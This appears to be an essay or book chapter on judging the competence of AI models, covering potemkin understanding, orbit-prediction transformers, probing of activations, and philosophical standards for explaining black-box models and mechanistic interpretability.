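Exams for people also depend on an assumption about how people go wrong. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. If *c* is the correct interpretation, a set of questions is a "keystone" when it is the smallest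 set for which, given any interpretation *f* that a person might have,

if *f* agrees with *c* on the keystone, then *f* agrees with *c* everywhere

A language model may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. If it answers the keystone questions about a concept correctly but still misinterprets the concept, it has what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

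"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used definitions as the keystone, the test that would show understanding in a person. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use that concept.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
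|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

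A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and, more seriously, to the assumption about people. Students memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues wrote that no human would give such a combination of answers, but they supported this with examples of the models' mistakes and did not give people the same test. People could also reasonably disagree about some of their material. For the psychological biases, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

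The models' failures may not show a lack of competence. A model that fails to write a haiku may understand the concept but be held back by something else, such as trouble counting syllables in text it receives as tokens. This explanation is less plausible when the model only has to classify an example. Even without human scores, the study shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model of this generation could use the concept. This is unsurprising, since textbooks and websites repeat the definitions. Models that also classified several examples correctly were only modestly more likely to succeed on further questions.

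Another of their tests does not rely on comparing models with people. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether the concept applied to what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. This kind of inconsistency may therefore be easier to remove than the gap between defining a concept and using it.

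Later studies have found related gaps. *CORE* (2025) reports that models that failed a mathematics exercise could usually still recite the definition of the concept it tested. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character knows with questions that require using that knowledge, for example to predict what the character will do. Accuracy was 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the second kind. Better prompts and further training each recovered part of the difference, so the models probably failed some of these questions despite having the competence to answer them.

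Newer models can mistake false definitions for correct ones. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), every model tested accepted 69 definitions that the researchers had falsified. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. The reasoning models sometimes supplied a missing qualification in their own reasoning and so overlooked that the definition lacked it.

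### Predicting orbits without a law of gravitation

Kepler could predict the positions of planets very accurately from the geometry of their orbits, which are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. It gives the force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

force is proportional to (*m*₁ × *m*₂) ÷ *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, and far more accurate than the assumption that each planet stays where it is.

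The researchers tested what the network had learned by training it a little further on a new task, predicting forces, and looking at how it extrapolated. A network that relied on Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples, because forces follow directly from masses and positions. The researchers gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this with five samples of systems, and the search found a different wrong formula each time. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave the masses, positions and velocities directly to a very simple predictor, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

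Networks trained on the board game Othello almost always predicted legal moves, but when they had to reconstruct the board, they often misplaced pieces in ways that left the same moves legal. Training a network to predict the next move does little to teach it to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves. The networks had still learned something useful about the board. A transformer first trained on Othello moves learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights.

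According to the main reply, the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the trained network and found that its tokens reflected real positions only roughly. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a network can't work out a force that depends on distance.

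Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. They then tried to read from the activations both the dimensions of the ellipse, which Kepler's method needs, and the force, which Newton's needs. They scored each reading by its fit, where 1 is perfect.

| | Network sees 100 positions | Network sees 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
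| Fit for the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Fit for the force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Error in predicting the orbit | Lower | Higher |

Two positions give a network little to fit an ellipse to, but they are enough to calculate the next step from the force. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network that followed Kepler predicted orbits better, so anyone who judged the two by their predictions would have preferred the one with the less accurate grasp of force.

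This reply explains much of the original failure, but it doesn't show that the second network had learned Newton's law in full. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network could not learn how force depends on the sun's mass. Liu and colleagues also looked for the force in the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use such knowledge on a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with an unnamed "outcome" for ten of them, and had to supply the other outcomes. The outcome was the gravitational force. In the printed example, one known value is 0.0000291 at coordinates (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, 26.06² + 7.01² ≈ 728, gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any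 other point gives the missing value there, such as about 0.0000323 at the last position. The models mostly did badly, although Newton's law appears in many textbooks. But nobody told them that the numbers were forces, and they had to write out hundreds of values, so the test doesn't show that they couldn't apply the law to a problem they recognised.

### What more than success?

Kepler's method is a real competence with a narrower range than Newton's. A network that follows it can predict orbits, but should not be expected to handle a comet that passes the sun once and never returns. A successful system should therefore also be tested on new cases to see how far its success extends. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that eleven leading models of the time often solved well-known logic puzzles but kept giving the familiar reasoning after a small change had made it wrong.

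Testing a system on new cases doesn't always reveal a lack of competence. Block's machine stores a response to anything a judge could say within the hour, and the stored-table adder stores the answer to every two-digit sum, so only a longer conversation or larger numbers would make them fail. A system's internal procedure is therefore important evidence, because it indicates how the system would behave in cases that nobody has tested. Someone who knew that the pneumonia network was using the hospital as a clue could have predicted that it would perform poorly in Indiana.

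Millière and Rathkopf reject the stricter requirement that a model's procedure resemble a person's. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that if a model matches human performance by a different method, that method can't be general. They argue that a model with a general algorithm for addition is competent at addition whether or not people add that way. A table of memorised sums fails their test because it can't deal with new sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit. By their standard, this doesn't count against its competence, which depends on how many sums the method gets right.

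They consider the reply that human thought must be the standard because it is the only clear example we have. They accept human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a condition of success. If the definition of a competence included its physical implementation in the brain, no silicon computer could have that competence, whatever experiments showed. Their argument applies to competence at a task. A psychologist who offers a network as a model of how people add does need it to use the same procedures people use.

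The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes the related charge that critics of neural networks exaggerate what people can do. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which combines defining mental abilities in human terms with overrating human performance. In "Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?" (2021), he applies this criticism to the complaint that networks need far more examples than children do. A child who turns a toy over for a minute sees it from many angles, and each view could count as an example.

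*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports Buckner with evidence that people's logical reasoning depends heavily on subject matter and that people who know a rule don't always apply it. In Peter Wason's card task, for example, most people fail to check a rule about letters and numbers correctly, but many more succeed when a rule of the same form concerns under-age drinking. If such errors don't show that people can't reason, similar errors don't show that a language model can't. It still matters how often people and models make these errors, so the lack of human scores greatly weakens the potemkin study.

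### Reading competence from activations

Because behaviour can mislead in both directions, researchers might instead look for competence directly inside the model. He, Nie and colleagues (2024; conference version 2025) tried this in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, using pairs of sentences such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". They tested three small models, each in a basic version and a chat version. They used the two methods that Hu and Frank compared, asking the model and comparing probabilities, and also trained a probe to tell good sentences from bad ones using the model's activations.

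On syntax, the probe scored 97%, asking the models scored 56.1%, and comparing probabilities fell in between. He, Nie and colleagues conclude that the models' competence exceeds their performance, and that probing could serve as a "reliable ground truth" for competence. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers about grammar but hardly changed the probe's scores, as one would expect if the models already had the information and training only made it easier to use.

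A probe can succeed through its own learning, however. To allow for this, the researchers also trained it on random numbers in place of each sentence's activations, and adjusted its score:

adjusted score = score on the model × 2 × (1 − score on random numbers)

A probe that scored 0.9 on the model's activations and 0.6 on random numbers would have an adjusted score of 0.72. The adjustment penalises a probe that memorises sentences, but it can't detect one that relies on a misleading clue in the activations. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories but actually detects which word is present, which works because many words nearly always belong to one category.

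A probe that finds the right information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property about as well as they did from models for which it was useful. Other researchers have deleted information from a model's activations and measured how this affected the model's output. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that deleting information that probes can easily recover does not always have much effect.

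He, Nie and colleagues' comparison includes no such deletion. It shows that the activations contain enough information for a trained classifier to separate good sentences from bad ones. Competence at judging grammar also requires the model to use that information. The probability comparison is better evidence that it does, because it depends on what the model itself does with its activations.

### Fluent language and other abilities

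People who write fluently about a subject can usually think about it too, so fluent text from a machine can easily persuade readers that the machine understands the subject. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal from functional linguistic competence in "Dissociating language and thought in large language models" (2024). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including which sentences are grammatical. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

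The distinction between formal and functional competence is independent of Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, because a system can perform below its formal or its functional competence. The evidence for separating formal from functional competence comes mainly from neuroscience. Some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can no longer produce or understand sentences but can still do arithmetic and play chess. Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models had become very good at formal competence, while their results on functional competence were uneven and often depended on special training or on connecting the model to other software.

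OpenAI's mathematical result of May 2026 shows that the verdict on reasoning is out of date. Models' social understanding seems less consistent than their reasoning, given the gap between knowing what a character believes and predicting what the character will do. But better models don't refute the distinction, because it never implied that machines would stay bad at reasoning. Models now receive extra training on solving problems, which fits the view that prediction alone was not enough.

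Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that a model with both competences might need separate mechanisms for them, as people seem to. High test scores can't show whether this is true. The 28 neurons that add months, hours and plain numbers in Llama-3.1-8B are a possible example of a specialised mechanism. They would be a better example if disabling them impaired the model's arithmetic but left its grammar intact.

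## What makes an explanation of a black-box model a good one

People who rely on a model or are affected by its decisions often want an explanation as well as a good test score. Zednik argues that the right explanation depends on who is asking and what they need to do. He divides Marr's three levels into four questions. The computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the physical system it happens.

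### One refused loan

Zednik's example is a system that has learned from past customers' records to estimate the risk of lending to new customers. Suppose it estimates one applicant's risk at 0.794 and the bank refuses the loan.

| Question | Answer | Who needs it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | This income, date of birth and address give a risk of 0.794 | The teller who enters the data | Whether 0.794 is high or low |
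| Why? | The risk is high because people with low incomes more often miss repayments | The loan officer, the applicant, a regulator | How the system combines the facts |
| How? | The system puts the applicant in a category that raises the risk | The developers | The hardware |
| Where? | On certain chips in a certain country | Hardware engineers, sometimes the applicant or a regulator | The grounds for the decision |

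Even the question of what the system does matters in practice, because a teller who doesn't know that dates must be entered as YYYYMMDD may get a meaningless score. To illustrate how the system might work, Zednik imagines that it has formed categories that roughly match character traits. It might class an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme as "foolhardy", although the bank's staff would notice nothing unusual. The question of where the system is physically implemented mostly interests engineers, but the country in which a bank stores its data affects which laws protect that data.

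According to Zednik, the loan officer, the applicant and the regulator should answer "why" by identifying the regularity in the system's environment that its scores follow. They do not need to look inside the system. This extends the why-part of Marr's top level. Marr explained why addition suits a cash register's task, but the answer to Zednik's question may be embarrassing, for example that the scores follow people's place of birth.

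Studying the environment may not be enough, because several regularities may fit the same scores. If past customers with low incomes mostly lived in a few districts, and many of them were born abroad, a regulator cannot tell from their records which of these facts the system uses. The regulator could change one entry on the form, run the system again and compare the scores. This experiment tests the system itself, though it still treats it as a black box. If only the address makes a difference, the regulator may also want to know whether the system uses it as a substitute for place of birth, which is partly a question about how the system works.

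### Is a description of function only a sketch?

Philosophers disagree about whether we can explain a system's behaviour by saying what it does and why, without saying how. Mechanists such as Carl Craver, David Kaplan and Gualtiero Piccinini hold that we explain a capacity by showing how organised parts produce it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, uses Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation.

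Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, turned this idea against an older view of how psychology relates to neuroscience. Barberis divides the older view into two claims: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are distinct kinds of explanation, and that they are autonomous from each other. The argument against it runs roughly as follows:

1. If functional analysis is autonomous from mechanistic explanation, the two are distinct kinds of explanation.
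2. A functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some structural details.
3. A sketch of a mechanism is not a distinct kind of explanation from the full account.
4. So functional analysis is not autonomous.

For example, "add the units, carry, add the tens" does not specify what holds the digits. Including the IBM 1620's memory positions and circuits would turn this sketch into a full explanation of that machine.

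Whether the first premise is true depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means that a functional analysis is complete without facts about parts, the premise is plausible, since a sketch is incomplete by definition. If it means only that researchers can discover and test the analysis without opening the system, the premise is false. Someone can study a machine's pattern of mistakes and work out that it carries digits, even if "it carries" is only a sketch.

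The second premise is more controversial. It is most plausible for analyses like those of Robert Cummins, a defender of autonomy, who explained a complex capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. It is plausible there because a mechanist can always ask which part of the system has each simpler capacity.

The premise is less plausible for the explanations defended by Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*. These identify a mathematical function that a system computes and show how, in its normal environment, computing that function amounts to exercising the capacity. One of her examples is a theory of reaching:

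movement = position of target − position of hand

If a cup is 30 cm to the right of someone's shoulder and 40 cm in front of it, and the hand is 10 cm to the right and 15 cm in front, subtracting the hand's position from the cup's shows that the hand has to move 20 cm to the right and 25 cm forward. This subtraction explains why the movement ends at the cup, and it would explain the same success in a robot arm. The explanation mentions no parts inside the system, so it doesn't look like an incomplete list of them.

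A mechanist can reply that the equation only describes the reach, and that a description can predict without explaining, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. But the subtraction also relates what the brain computes to where the cup is, which explains why computing this function leads to a successful reach and computing another would not. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the disagreement may depend on whether tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them. If they are, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. At least some tasks seem to be independent, since the rules of shopping define a cash register's task without mentioning the register.

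### Which account predicts better?

For some behaviours, adding mechanistic details to a functional account improves it little, though we would expect a larger improvement if the account were only a sketch. McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted from the training objective, without looking at any circuits, that GPT-4 would decode common ciphers better than rare ones. A complete map of GPT-4's circuits might have led to the same prediction with far more work, but it would not have covered the other models they tested.

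Too much detail can also make an explanation less general. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite research in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly constant across training stages and model sizes, while the components that carried them out changed. An explanation that named the components might therefore be wrong about the next version of a model, even though its description of the steps still held. Mechanists can accept this example, since the steps are part of a mechanism. The prediction about ciphers is harder for them to accommodate because it specifies no steps.

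Other failures are easier to predict by examining the network's internals. CLIP, an image model from 2021, learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how written labels could make it misclassify objects. For example, it classified an apple with the word "phone" stuck on it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects.

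Somebody might still have guessed the weakness from CLIP's training, because a word visible in a picture is often a good clue to its caption. Qwen3-4B's errors in adding long numbers support the mechanists more clearly. A sum is not inherently harder when the quantity behind a carry is just below a whole number. The model's errors cluster there only because it rounds down an imprecise estimate. The mechanists' demand is therefore reasonable for failures like these, but too strict to apply to every explanation.

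### How much detail to include

In both examples, the right explanation depends on which details affect the behaviour. Philosophers use the term proportionality for the requirement that an explanation include all the details that make a difference and no others. In an example by Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The proportional explanation is that the thing was red. "Scarlet" is too specific because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too general because it would have ignored blue.

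Suppose the refused applicant earns £21,300, and the bank's system rejects anyone who earns less than £26,000 and whose other details are the same. "You earn less than £26,000" is a proportional explanation. "You earn £21,300" wrongly suggests that the exact figure mattered, and a printout of every weight would hide the one fact the applicant needs. "Your circumstances were unsuitable" doesn't tell the applicant what to change. But if a developer asks why the risk was 0.794 and not 0.790, the exact income does matter, so the explanation should include it.

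By the standard of proportionality, the best level of description depends on the question. The general pattern McCoy and colleagues predicted depended little on the details of GPT-4's circuits, since o1, a different model, also decoded probable messages more easily. But the way Qwen3-4B represents a carry did affect its errors. Proportionality is still hard to apply to a black box, because it requires knowing what the system would have done in other cases.

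### Simplified models of a black box

One way to find out is to test many similar cases and summarise the results in a simpler model. LIME, an influential method from 2016, does this for one decision at a time. It makes altered copies of the refused application, has the original system classify or score each one, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the original. With invented numbers, the equation might be

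risk ≈ 0.794 − 0.02 × (extra income in £1,000s) + 0.01 × (extra debt in £1,000s)

If the bank refuses loans when the risk is above 0.7, the applicant learns that another £5,000 of income would be enough to get the loan, because it would lower the risk to 0.694. The equation doesn't work for large changes. For an extra £40,000, it gives an impossible risk of −0.006.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected in 2019, in a passage that Kästner and Crook quote, that such methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". She prefers models that people can understand from the start, such as decision trees, and argues that they are often about as accurate as neural networks. Boris Babic and colleagues called the understanding that simplified models seem to offer "fool's gold". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs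 the objection as an argument:

1. A simplified model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It does not always give the same answers as the original.
3. A model with both of these faults probably does not provide much understanding of the original.
4. So simplified models do not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a simple model always gave the same answers as the original, nobody would need the original. He rejects the third premise because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults. One example is the ideal gas law:

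*PV* = *nRT*

Here *P* is pressure, *V* is volume, *n* is the amount of gas, *R* is a constant and *T* is temperature. The law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact. A more complicated equation that allows for their interactions is more accurate, but the simple law still helps students understand why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside. Similarly, a model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions let biologists isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

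Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are useful in the same way. They keep the explanation simple, mark unimportant factors by setting them to zero, and focus the explanation on small changes that an applicant might make. LIME has also exposed mistakes, such as a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

One weakness in the comparison with physics is that physicists know when the gas law is accurate, whereas users of LIME may not know how far its equation applies. Fleisher concedes that LIME and another method, SHAP, can disagree about which features mattered most in the same decision, and that some of these methods can be manipulated. For instance, if LIME's altered applications don't look like real ones, a lender could build a system that discriminates against real applicants but treats the altered ones fairly.

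Fleisher is right about explanations that people can check against the original model. The bank can enter an extra £5,000 of income and see whether its system approves the loan. If it does, the applicant has learned something true and useful, even though the system does not use a linear equation.

Rudin is right when the question is how the system works, or what it will do in cases unlike those used to build the simplified model. Suppose a simple model reproduces 98% of the bank's past decisions from income alone, but the system actually relies on district, and incomes are low in the districts it treats as risky. A rejected applicant from one of those districts who gets a pay rise and reapplies will be rejected again. Fleisher's own standard rules out this explanation, because he requires the stated reason for a decision to be the one that drove it. Rudin's advice is also sound wherever a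 model people can read predicts repayment as well as a network does, since nobody then needs a second model to explain the first.

A language model's account of its own reasoning can fail in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Haiku describes adding numbers by carrying the 1. That method gives the right sum, but the description would mislead anyone who used it to predict the effect of changing the model's internal features.

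### Standards for mechanistic interpretability

Kästner and Crook accept that methods such as LIME answer particular questions, but argue that safety requires an account of how a system's parts work together. Such an account could help people anticipate how the system will behave in untested situations. They recommend that researchers use methods from biology, dividing a function into simpler ones, finding the parts responsible for each, intervening on those parts, and checking the results against several kinds of evidence.

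Chris Olah and colleagues' main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image network. They traced it through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded much like the original. This is a demanding test because building a working circuit from an explanation requires the explanation to be quite specific.

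The example covers only one ability in the early layers of one network, which is far from an account of a whole system. Kästner and Crook respond to several objections to going further. One is that GPT-3 alone has 175 billion parameters, but they answer that patterns recur within networks, so researchers need not study each parameter. Another is that biologists still do not understand the brain, but Kästner and Crook answer that researchers have complete access to a network and can perform any experiment on it. Jonas and Kording had the same advantages with the Atari's processor, however, and standard methods still did not explain how it worked.

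Kästner and Crook also hope that findings from one model will apply to others, which would help research keep up with new models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) says that explanation still lags behind what models can do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic:

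- It concerns the model itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to real entities in the model.
- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. A simplified model that gave the same output as the bank's system for every application would have only behavioural faithfulness.

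These conditions exclude some useful explanations. An idealisation such as LIME's does not describe real parts of the model, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that other kinds of explanation can still be valuable. They also concede that an account of a model may not explain a larger system that contains it. For example, an account of the small language model that helped solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would leave out the voting that removed its mistakes. Explanatory faithfulness also assumes there is one correct explanation to match, but researchers have found that several algorithms can fit the same network.

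The conditions also admit explanations that are of little use. A complete list of a model's weights and calculations seems to satisfy all four. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore discuss what makes one valid explanation better than another. They mention two teams that published apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. The virtues they recommend include accuracy, simplicity, success on new data and being "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

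log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Suppose that the first term is −4 and the complexity is 10, for a total of −14. Adding an exception might raise the first term to −1. If the exception adds 5 to the complexity, the total falls to −16, so the original explanation is better. If it adds only 2, the total rises to −13, so the original was not hard to vary. The verdict thus depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right measure for interpretability is an open question.

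Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare several existing methods by these standards. Circuit explanations do well on accuracy and causes but poorly on unification, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and seldom look for general laws. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

The carrying adder shows why this could be a good test. Without an explanation, the obvious way to prove that the adder gets every two-digit sum right is to run all 10,000. Someone who knows that it carries can check the 100 entries in its table and how it handles the carry, then use these to prove that every sum is right. The false explanation that it stores whole sums would not shorten the proof. A better explanation therefore allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that nobody knows how to get informative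 guarantees this way for much larger models.

Papers from 2026 propose similar standards. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) measures an explanation's quality by its faithfulness and complexity, and treats the search for a good one as an optimisation problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to predict new examples and to be testable by intervention. It adds that every such explanation is relative to a particular behaviour and range of examples. There is still no agreed standard, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

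Hu and colleagues warn that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. They describe an experiment on the brain activity that prepares a mouse to move. The activity soon returned to normal when researchers briefly silenced one side of the relevant area, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and help restore the other, which neither result would have shown alone. Language models can likewise partly compensate for the loss of an attention head.

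All these standards assume that people could understand a network's workings if someone explained them well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of suitable AI systems. The alternative is that models rely heavily on "alien concepts" that affect their behaviour but that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for explanatory optimism, but invite others to prove or refute it. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are only weak evidence for it, because people already had the concept of a curve.
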